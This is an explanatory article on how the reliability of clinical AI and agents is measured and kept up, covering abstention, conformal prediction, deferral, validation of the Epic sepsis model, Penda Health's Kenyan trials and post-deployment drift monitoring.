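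Early disagreement is a more useful signal than final agreement. When the eight answers differed, the system retrieved evidence and tried again until they matched or it had completed eight rounds. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% when the answers matched at once and 58.2% when they took four rounds, although the final vote was unanimous in both cases. Final agreement distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.512, compared with 0.677 for first-round agreement. The prompt for later rounds also instructed the model to answer "towards lower entropy", which means with less uncertainty, so the prompt itself produced some of the agreement. Doctors should therefore see the first vote as well as the last.

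The researchers also challenged unanimous answers with retrieved documents that argued against them. Wrong answers changed in 14% to 26.5% of cases and right ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is a good reason to call a clinician, but most wrong answers did not change.

Checking one model's answer with a model from a different company helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a much smaller exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four models got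 the same 6 of 46 questions wrong. A second company's model is probably a better check on Mrs Hall's diagnosis than another copy of the first, but its errors aren't independent of the first model's.

### Withholding an answer

If a system can identify its doubtful answers, it can abstain, which means withholding an answer and passing the case to a clinician. Abstention trades the share of cases answered against the error rate among them:

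coverage = cases answered ÷ all cases

selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases answered

System B from the earlier example got 76 of its 80 confident answers and 4 of its 20 doubtful ones right. If it answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its selective risk is 20%. If it withholds the 20 doubtful answers, its coverage falls to 80% and its selective risk to 5%, but it also withholds four correct answers. System A can't reduce its risk this way because it states the same confidence every time.

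A system can also abstain too much. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 on its own submitted no diagnosis in 59.8% of cases. Its accuracy over all cases was only 34.2%, but it was right in about 85% of those it answered. With the retrieved notes and the review, it answered 91.6% of cases and was right in about 93% of them. Better evidence increased both the share of cases answered and the accuracy of those answers, which changing the threshold for abstaining can't do.

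Developers can choose a threshold by testing several on questions with known answers. Suppose that at one threshold, a system answers 100 questions and gets five wrong. If its true error rate were 15%, it would make five or fewer errors less than 0.2% of the time, so the developers can be fairly sure that the true rate is lower. Wang and colleagues applied this kind of test to the unanimous MedQA answers, correcting for the number of thresholds they tried. With the error rate limited to 15%, the system answered 55% of the questions and got 9% of those wrong. With more questions for choosing the threshold, it could answer 89%.

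The guarantee holds only for new questions that resemble those used for calibration. When the researchers combined two sets of exam questions, no threshold passed. Abstention can also harm some patients while improving average results. Tang and Chen cite earlier work in which abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions because calibration differed between diseases.

### Conformal prediction

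A system that is unsure of one diagnosis can return several. Conformal prediction chooses how many to include so that the set contains the correct diagnosis at a chosen rate. With 99 past patients whose diagnoses are known, and a target error rate of 10%, it works as follows:

1. For each past patient, record the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model found the correct diagnosis unlikely.
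2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.87.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a score of 0.87 or less, which means a probability of at least 13%.

If the model gives Mrs Hall a 60% probability of pneumonia, 15% of heart failure and no more than 10% of anything else, her set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The rule works because, if Mrs Hall resembles the past patients, the score of her correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, or slightly more if there are ties. The model's own probabilities don't have to be calibrated. For n past patients and an error rate of α, the cutoff rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

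The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as patients. With only 99 past patients, one hospital's true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. (In conformal prediction, coverage means the share of sets that contain the correct answer, not the share of cases answered.)

The average can also hide poor coverage in some groups of patients. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in four-fifths of the population and 70% in the rest, overall coverage is still 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found that coverage in photographs of skin lesions was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports similar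 shortfalls in several clinically important groups of American hospital patients.

A hospital can calibrate each group separately, but it needs at least nine past patients per group for a 90% target, and many more for a stable result. With fewer than nine, the set has to include every diagnosis. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) points out that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible patient profile without further assumptions.

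The guarantee also fails when patients or equipment change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models on microscope images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target at two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. An agent's steps also depend on its earlier steps, so a hospital would need to calibrate on complete runs rather than treat each step as a separate case.

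Mehrtens and colleagues warn against letting software handle the cases in which the set contains one diagnosis and referring the rest, because the guarantee applies to all sets taken together, not to single-diagnosis sets alone. With only two possible answers, a system could reach 90% coverage by returning both answers for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. A hospital that wants to automate some cases should test the error rate among those cases directly, as Wang and colleagues did.

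### Tests of deferral with clinicians

A low error rate among the cases a system answers doesn't show that deferral helps patients, because clinicians also make mistakes on the cases deferred to them. Developers can therefore train a system to defer when a clinician is likely to do better. Deferring whenever the model is unsure is simpler and may work about as well. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) compared the two approaches on familiar and unfamiliar data and found deferral based on uncertainty promising.

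In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system that chooses between the software's reading and the clinician's. On past mammograms from British screening, the system reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. But the clinicians had read those mammograms under ordinary conditions, and they might read differently if they received only the cases that were difficult for the software.

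According to *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), researchers usually simulate clinicians instead of using real readings. The paper's system uses human readings and can decide alone, ask a clinician and show the software's advice, or ask a clinician without showing it. Withholding the advice could reduce over-reliance when the advice is likely to mislead.

The best clinical evidence comes from a related approach, in which software determines how much human review each case gets. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 80,000 women to standard screening, with two radiologists per mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest risk scores and one read the others. Screening with AI found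 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, and required 44% fewer readings.

The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from allocating their attention. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using software to direct clinicians' time, but not letting it decide cases without a clinician.

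### Thresholds for advice and for action

A system should need more confidence to act than to advise. Let p be the probability that an action is right, G the gain if it is right, and H the harm if it is wrong, both compared with asking a clinician first. Acting is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

p > H ÷ (G + H)

If Mrs Hall's agent sends an antibiotic order straight to the pharmacy instead of asking her doctor first, the gain may be only a few minutes, while a wrong order could cause a severe allergic reaction. If the harm is nine times the gain, the agent should send the order without asking only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

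Suppose the agent drafts the order instead, and the doctor stops two-thirds of the wrong orders and approves all the right ones. The expected harm falls to three times the gain, and the threshold falls to 75%, but only because the doctor reviews the drafts. In the CORA experiment, physicians whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. A doctor who doesn't know the answer would probably catch fewer errors. If she approves every draft without reading it, the threshold for drafts should also be 90%.

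The harm also depends on whether someone can undo the action. Lin and colleagues point out that two agents with the same chance of failure can need different supervision, because opening the wrong file is easy to reverse and sending an email to the wrong person may not be. Their argument is about agents in general, but it applies equally to hospitals. A pharmacist can cancel an order for penicillin only until the patient receives the dose. An agent could therefore be allowed to open records and order routine repeat tests at one threshold, but need a doctor's approval for any drug.

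Whatever the threshold, developers should compare it with the probability that the whole run is right. In the six-step example with independent errors, each step is 95% likely to be right and would pass a 90% threshold, but the whole run is right only 73.5% of the time, which is too low even for the draft.

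## Validation before routine use

If a hospital requires an agent to be 90% likely to be right before acting, it has to know how often the agent is right about the hospital's own patients. Developers usually start by testing on old records. Few systems reach the last stage, a trial that compares patient outcomes with and without the system.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
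|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Developers test the model on patients they held back from the data used to build it | Overfitting | Faults that the training and test data share, such as a poor definition of the disease |
| External validation | Researchers test the finished model on patients from other places or times | Whether its ranking and stated risks hold up elsewhere | Whether they hold up at a hospital outside the study |
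| Silent trial | The system runs on live patients, but clinicians don't see its output | Missing inputs, local calibration and the number of alerts | What clinicians would do with the output |
| Limited release | A few clinicians use the system under close supervision | Ignored alerts, over-reliance and extra time per patient | A reliable estimate of the effect on patients |
| Trial with patient outcomes | Researchers compare patients whose clinicians have the system with patients whose clinicians don't | Whether patients do better | Whether a later version or another hospital would have the same result |

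Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that US health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model, a form of logistic regression, on 405,000 patient encounters. In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

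*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, and its alerts had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. In 1,000 such hospitalisations, it would flag about 23 of the 70 with sepsis and raise about 158 false alarms.

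Epic calculated its model's accuracy correctly, but it defined sepsis by billing codes. University of Michigan researchers used clinical signs of when sepsis began, as one of them explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If Mrs Hall's doctor has already ordered antibiotics, the doctor learns nothing new from a score that rises because of the order. An internal test would not reveal either problem, however many patients it included, because the test data use billing codes and antibiotic orders in the same way as the training data.

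*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients or encounters and found an average AUC of 0.65, consistent with Michigan's result. But results varied widely. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital that read only one of these studies could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one it read.

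Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before they switch it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score cutoff at each one that would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

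| Measure | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the old version's AUC at its best site (0.84) was higher than the new version's at its worst (0.82), so performance depended about as much on the hospital as on the model. The thresholds differed even more. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody could have predicted this from the AUCs.

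The last row of the table covers patients who, like Mrs Hall, have just arrived. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no complete blood count yet, because those scores vary too much. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases, and the model can't help them even if its AUC is high.

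The results also depend on what counts as a prediction, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. At Michigan, 13% of the encounters in which the score ever crossed the threshold involved sepsis, but only about 1 in 69 of the individual scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. The first figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, and the second to a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

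Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives. They report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many patients a local test needs

Since results vary so much between hospitals, each hospital needs to test the model on its own patients. For the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the approximate 95% interval is:

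O:E × e^(±1.96 × √((1 − r) ÷ O))

Here O is the number of patients who had the outcome and r is their share of all patients. Suppose a model predicts 100 cases of sepsis among 1,000 patients and 100 occur. The ratio is 1, the square root is √(0.9 ÷ 100), or 0.095, and the interval runs from e^(−0.186) to e^(0.186), or 0.83 to 1.20. Although the ratio is 1, the data are also compatible with the model overestimating the number of cases by a fifth or underestimating it by a sixth.

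| Patients tested | Patients with sepsis | 95% interval if the ratio is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.56 to 1.80 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.91 to 1.10 |

Whether 1,000 patients are enough depends on the decision. Suppose the hospital gives antibiotics when the stated risk is 15% or higher, and the true ratio is 1.20. A patient with a stated risk of 10% has a true risk of 12%, so the advice stays the same. A patient with a stated risk of 14% has a true risk of about 17% and should have received antibiotics. A hospital where many patients score close to the threshold therefore needs a larger sample.

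A test on 1,000 patients would easily catch a gross error. If the model predicted 200 cases and 100 occurred, the ratio of observed to predicted cases would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.60, which rules out good calibration. Subgroups are harder to check because they contain fewer cases. In a subgroup of 750 patients with 45 cases, a ratio of 1 would have an interval of 0.75 to 1.33. The suggested minimum for a calibration curve is 200 cases, about twice the number in the full sample.

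A hospital with ten eligible patients a day would need 100 days to test the software on 1,000 patients and more than a year to test it on 4,000. It can save time by using past records, but only if it can reconstruct the data the software would have had at the moment of each prediction. The inputs cannot include, for example, a lactate result that the laboratory reported an hour after the prediction.

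### Silent trials and limited releases

A silent trial avoids this problem because the software receives the data as they arrive. The trial also shows whether the data arrive at all. If the laboratory files lactate under a code that the software doesn't recognise, Mrs Hall's 2.6 will be missing from every calculation, and a test on tidy research data would not reveal the error.

Hiding the output also prevents alerts from affecting the outcomes used to judge the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient had organ damage and staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. It could also lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage, which would make a correct alert look false. The four health systems were already showing the new model's alerts to staff,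 so either could have happened. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

iAfrica's *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* describes a silent trial outside hospitals. For four months in four districts, software interpreted cases of feverish illness while village health workers made their own assessments without seeing its output. The two reportedly agreed very often, but the organisers have published no percentage or number of cases. High agreement would not prove that the software is accurate either, since it and the health workers could misjudge the same cases. The pilot did uncover practical problems, including shortages of supplies and unreliable connections. In the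 next phase, the health workers will see the software's interpretation.

A limited release lets the hospital observe how clinicians respond to the output. It can count how often they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, as the CORA experiment did, but with real patients and ordinary time pressure. It can also measure whether they keep up with the alerts. At the 60% thresholds, the new Epic model produced 21 to 35 high scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

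The main use of a limited release is to find faults while they are still easy to fix, since a few dozen patients are too few to show whether anyone's health improved. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, went through several rounds of limited release. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Penda first built decision trees for common conditions into its record system, but they could not cover the variety of cases its clinicians saw. It then tried an early language-model assistant. Care improved in some respects, but Penda concluded that it had to time the assistant's interruptions better, avoid tiring clinicians with alerts and persuade more of them to use the assistant.

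### Extra tests for agents

An agent needs tests that a risk score doesn't. A risk score always returns the same number for the same inputs, but an agent may search for different documents or word its conclusion differently on each run, and it depends on tools that can fail.

| Test | Example with Mrs Hall | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Run her case 20 times | The same advice about antibiotics every time |
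| Tool failure | Make the NEWS2 calculator return an error or an impossible score of 60 | A report of the failure instead of an invented score |
| Missing data | Remove her lactate | A request for the test, or lower confidence |
| Conflicting data | Add a note that she has no allergies | A warning about the conflict |
| Fixed version | Record the model, instructions, settings and tools | The same versions in testing and in use |
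| Process | Compare every search and tool call with the chart | The right patient, numbers and guideline |

Repeated runs can separate two kinds of unreliability. An agent that is right in 80% of tests may get the same 80 of 100 cases right every time, or it may get each case right on four runs out of five. Running each case once can't distinguish these patterns, but a hospital would handle them differently. For the first pattern, the hospital could try to identify the 20 difficult cases, and for the second, it could run every case several times and compare the answers.

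Repeating a case a few times is not enough to find occasional errors. If an agent gives different advice about the same patient in 10% of runs, ten runs have only a 65% chance of including at least one such answer. Twenty runs raise the chance to 88%, and 29 raise it to 95%.

Fan and colleagues recommend injecting faults to see whether an agent notices tool outputs that are missing, failed or contradictory. They suggest doing this in a simulation of the hospital's systems, where a wrong order can't reach a patient. Even if an agent handles 100 out of 100 injected faults correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

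Fan and colleagues also want developers to score the process, because an agent can reach a correct answer through faulty steps. If it opens another patient's record and recommends antibiotics, the recommendation may be right by luck. A test that scores only the answer would count this as a success, although the same mistake could kill the next patient. They advise scoring observable steps, such as searches and tool outputs, instead of the written reasoning, which nobody can verify.

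These results apply only to the version tested. Yost, Callas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, warn that vendors update commercial language models without notice. They cite a study in which a widely used model's accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% within four months. They also cite an analysis of radiology studies that used language models, in which only 21.5% of the studies gave the model's version and the date of access, 43% gave the full prompts, and 17.2% gave the settings that control randomness. A hospital could not repeat most of these studies or check whether the researchers tested the same model it is about to buy.

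### Penda Health's trials in Kenya

The best evidence so far on whether language-model advice helps real patients comes from Penda's clinics. Penda's current tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes in the background. A green signal means it found no problem, yellow offers advice about a minor concern, and red warns of a critical one. According to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his heart. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

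Penda and OpenAI published a first study in 2025, covering nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

Results in the same study depended heavily on how clinicians responded to the alerts. At first, they ignored more than 35% of critical warnings, and managers had to track the ignored alerts and coach staff. Two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts, and in one case they had ignored several red ones. Visits also took longer (a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0), so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time with each patient. OpenAI also had an interest in the result,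 which made an independent trial more important.

PATH (2025), a global health non-profit, announced such a trial in March 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in the summer of 2026. ReachMD reports that the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it. Because they assigned clinicians instead of patients, a clinician who learned something from an alert didn't then treat patients in the comparison group. Clinicians at the same clinic could still have learned from one another, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller.

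The trial covered almost 10,000 encounters, and AI Consult cost four US cents per patient. Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure, such as death or symptoms that didn't resolve.

ReachMD reports a higher failure rate with AI Consult (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), while WEMU reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. The decrease probably comes from an analysis that adjusted for differences between the groups. Neither figure is good evidence of benefit or harm.

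The trial was too small to settle the question. With 10,000 encounters, it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to about 1.3%, by a simple calculation that ignores the grouping of patients by clinician. Few primary care tools are likely to prevent a third of failures. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who co-authored the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the same calculation, that number would be enough to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%.

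The better grades are also weaker evidence of better care than they seem, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and the physicians graded the notes. Without the tool, a clinician who examined a child's ears but didn't record it would get a worse grade for the same care. Some of the gain in treatment plans is probably real, since choosing the wrong drug is an error however well it is documented.

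A hospital in London or Boston can't assume it would see the same gain. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cautions that the findings may not apply to richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Penda's clinical officers see patients on their own, so a second check may help them more than it would help a doctor with colleagues nearby. GPT-4o was also an old model when the results appeared. A newer model might give better advice, but nobody has shown that clinicians would heed its alerts more often.

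Other randomised studies of language models have measured physicians' reasoning instead of patients' health. Fan and colleagues cite one that found no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning and another in which physicians made better management decisions. They also cite a randomised comparison in which a conversational system received better ratings than primary care physicians on most measures of consultation quality, but the patients were actors.

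### How many systems have reached a trial

Most clinical AI has much less evidence behind it than AI Consult does. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
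| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde linked devices to trials through ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed, and may have missed trials listed in other registries or under a different product name. But even if the search had missed nine out of ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have none. A stronger objection is that some devices don't need such a trial. If software only measures the width of a blood vessel on a scan, comparing its measurements with an expert's may be enough. This objection doesn't apply to software that tells a doctor whom to treat.

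Sepsis models have a similar record. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found external validation in 27 of 75 studies and prospective evidence in only three.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of external and prospective tests of agents. Fan and colleagues sorted their 557 studies into five levels, from static benchmarks to prospective tests in clinical workflows. They describe external and prospective testing as uncommon but don't report how many studies reached each level. Even such a count might overstate how often agents are tested at other hospitals, because their "external evaluation" level also includes reader studies and independent expert assessment.

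*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* reviews 21 studies of systems that combine a language model with explicit rules or structured knowledge. Nine of the studies tested the system on independent data, but the sample is small and may not represent agents in general. Fan and colleagues cite a larger review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care and 1.2% assessed calibration or uncertainty.

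### What the reporting guidelines cover

A hospital that finds a validation study still has to judge whether to believe it. Several guidelines help, and four cover most studies of clinical decision support done before a full trial.

| Guideline | Applies to | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Studies that build or test a prediction model | A full description of the predictors, outcomes, sample size, missing data and performance | Whether the study is biased |
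| PROBAST+AI | Appraisals of those studies | A judgement of bias in the choice of participants, predictors, outcomes and analysis, and of whether the study fits the intended setting | Whether the model helps patients |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Studies that develop, tune or evaluate a language model | Details of the model, its prompts and how the researchers evaluated it | Whether the answers are safe to act on |
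| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Evidence on how clinicians use the system, on safety, and on useful and spurious alerts | The effect on patients' health |

A study can follow its reporting guideline and still describe a model that is unfit for clinical use. Yost and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts survival after bladder removal for cancer. Its developers followed TRIPOD+AI and reported that the model ranked patients well, but that its predicted survival times were too inaccurate for counselling individual patients. The guideline worked as intended, because a doctor who reads the paper will know not to quote those times to a patient.

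A study can follow a reporting guideline and still put important results where readers may miss them. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, but the main tables of their Epic study contain no measure of calibration, and the calibration plots are in a supplement. A hospital that wants to use the score as a percentage would need to check those plots.

According to Yost and colleagues, the reporting of language-model studies has not improved since the TRIPOD-LLM guideline was published. They argue that journals and regulators should make such checks compulsory.

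None of the four was written for agents, and Fan and colleagues find that no current guideline fully covers an agent's tools, permissions, memory or record of actions. They propose that early clinical studies also report logs of the agent's actions and of every case in which it abstained, called a clinician or was overruled. For full trials, they would add the agent's version, its tools, the actions it may take without approval and the arrangements for human oversight. A hospital could then check whether a vendor's agent has the same tools and permissions as the one in the trial.

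## Monitoring after deployment

An AI system can perform worse a year after a hospital buys it, even if the same version did well in a trial. The patients, their treatment or the data may have changed while the software stayed the same.

### Why a validated system gets worse

Suppose a sepsis model was well calibrated when Mrs Hall's hospital switched it on. Any of these changes could make its stated risks wrong:

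| What changes | Example | Stated risks become |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A new walk-in clinic treats the milder infections, so patients who reach the hospital are sicker than their measurements suggest | Too low |
| Treatment | Family doctors start antibiotics earlier | Too high |
| Coding | Staff record sepsis more readily | Too low on paper, though patients are the same |
| Laboratory equipment | A new analyser gives higher procalcitonin readings | Too high |

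Changes that spoil a model's calibration are common after deployment. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples in which the cause was a new way of measuring an input. It also cites EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery that soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved so fast.

An agent has more parts that can change. The hospital may edit the agent's instructions, a supplier may alter a tool, or the language model's provider may update the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider that changes how it delivers a model and one that replaces the model. The provider might not tell the hospital about either change.

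An agent can also get worse when its sources go out of date. If NICE revises its sepsis guideline and the hospital's index still holds the old page, the agent will cite a rule that no longer applies.

### How far calibration drifts

Calibration drift is the worsening of calibration over time. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. A calibration slope below 1 means the stated risks are too spread out.

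| System | AUC before release | AUC after month 6 | Slope before release | Slope in months 1–6 | Slope after month 6 | Wait for outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Adverse outcomes after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 7–30 days |

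A hospital should track both a model's AUC and its calibration slope. In the first six months, the sepsis model's AUC fell by only 0.01, so a hospital that tracked the AUC alone would have noticed almost nothing. In the same period, the scan model's AUC fell by 0.03 while its calibration slope was still 0.95, so a hospital that tracked only the slope could have missed the decline.

Other models have drifted over longer periods. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* tested a model of severe tooth loss, built on the 2016 round of an American health survey, on later rounds. By 2024 the ratio of observed to expected cases had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, while the AUC had fallen only from 0.86 to 0.85. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, a study of 103,404 Dutch operations, the same ratio for EuroSCORE II ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 across three-month periods.

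How well a model stays calibrated may also depend on its type. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, built seven kinds of model on 2006 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next seven years. Only the neural network stayed calibrated, although all seven maintained their discrimination.

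Drift doesn't always affect decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on several years of records from two German hospitals. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but not for acute kidney injury, and net benefit did not change significantly for any of the three. Most of the researchers work for a company that sells such software, but the result is plausible because ADNEX's miscalibration also had little effect on its net benefit at a 10% threshold.

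### What to record and which signals come first

For every prediction, a monitoring system should log the time, the inputs, the output, the clinician's response and eventually the outcome. For a language model, it should also link each visit to the version, prompts and settings used. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), investigators would need these details if problems were discovered later.

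Most of these signals are available long before the outcomes:

| Signal | Available | Possible reasons for a sudden change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late inputs | At once | The laboratory renamed its lactate code |
| Abstentions | At once | Unfamiliar patients, or a tool that has stopped working |
| Alert rate | Within a day | An outbreak, or a new analyser |
| Overrides | Within a day | Worse advice, or a redesigned screen |
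| Outcomes | Days to months | Drift, better treatment or new coding |

In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data increased before or as calibration worsened. They were much more closely associated with the decline than changes in patients' age or other demographics were. Overrides had no clear association with it. The study covered four systems at one organisation, which is too few to establish a general rule, but missing inputs are easy to count and worth fixing anyway.

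Overrides are hard to interpret because they depend on how the software presents its advice. A health informatics chief at the New York health system NYU Langone told TechTarget, for its article *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, that clinicians dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor contributed. The advice itself may not have improved.

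The alert rate can expose a serious problem within days. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, one hospital turned off its sepsis model because a change in patients and their symptoms had set off so many alerts. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports a 43% increase, while Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report that the alert rate more than doubled. Many hospitals had fewer patients than usual, so the first figure probably measures total alerts and the second alerts per patient.

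### How an alarm works

Monitoring software has to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a model assigns an average sepsis risk of 20% to 100 patients each month, so the hospital expects 20 cases. By chance alone, the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 4. A simple control chart raises an alarm if the count is more than three standard deviations from the expected number, here below 8 or above 32.

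That rule catches sudden, large changes but is slow to detect small ones. If the true rate fell to 14%, the count would drop below 8 in only about 2% of months. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small differences:

new sum = previous sum + expected cases − observed cases − 2

If the result is negative, the sum resets to 0. Subtracting 2 each month stops small chance differences from accumulating. The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 16.

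| Month | Expected | Observed | Added to the sum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 6 | 16 (alarm) |

None of these counts would have triggered an alarm on the control chart. With these settings, one model would have a false alarm by chance about once in 28 years, but a hospital that monitored 50 models this way would have nearly two a year. A second sum, with expected and observed cases swapped, would detect predicted risks that are too low. If outcomes take a month to arrive, every alarm comes a month later.

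### Who acts on an alarm

Someone has to investigate the cause of an alarm before changing the model. If the lactate feed has failed, the hospital should repair it and perhaps hide the score until the feed works. If the model has become unreliable for one group, such as patients on chemotherapy, the hospital can stop using it for that group. If the stated risks are wrong for all groups, it can recalibrate them. If nobody can explain the alarm and the errors could harm patients, it should switch the model off and return to NEWS2.

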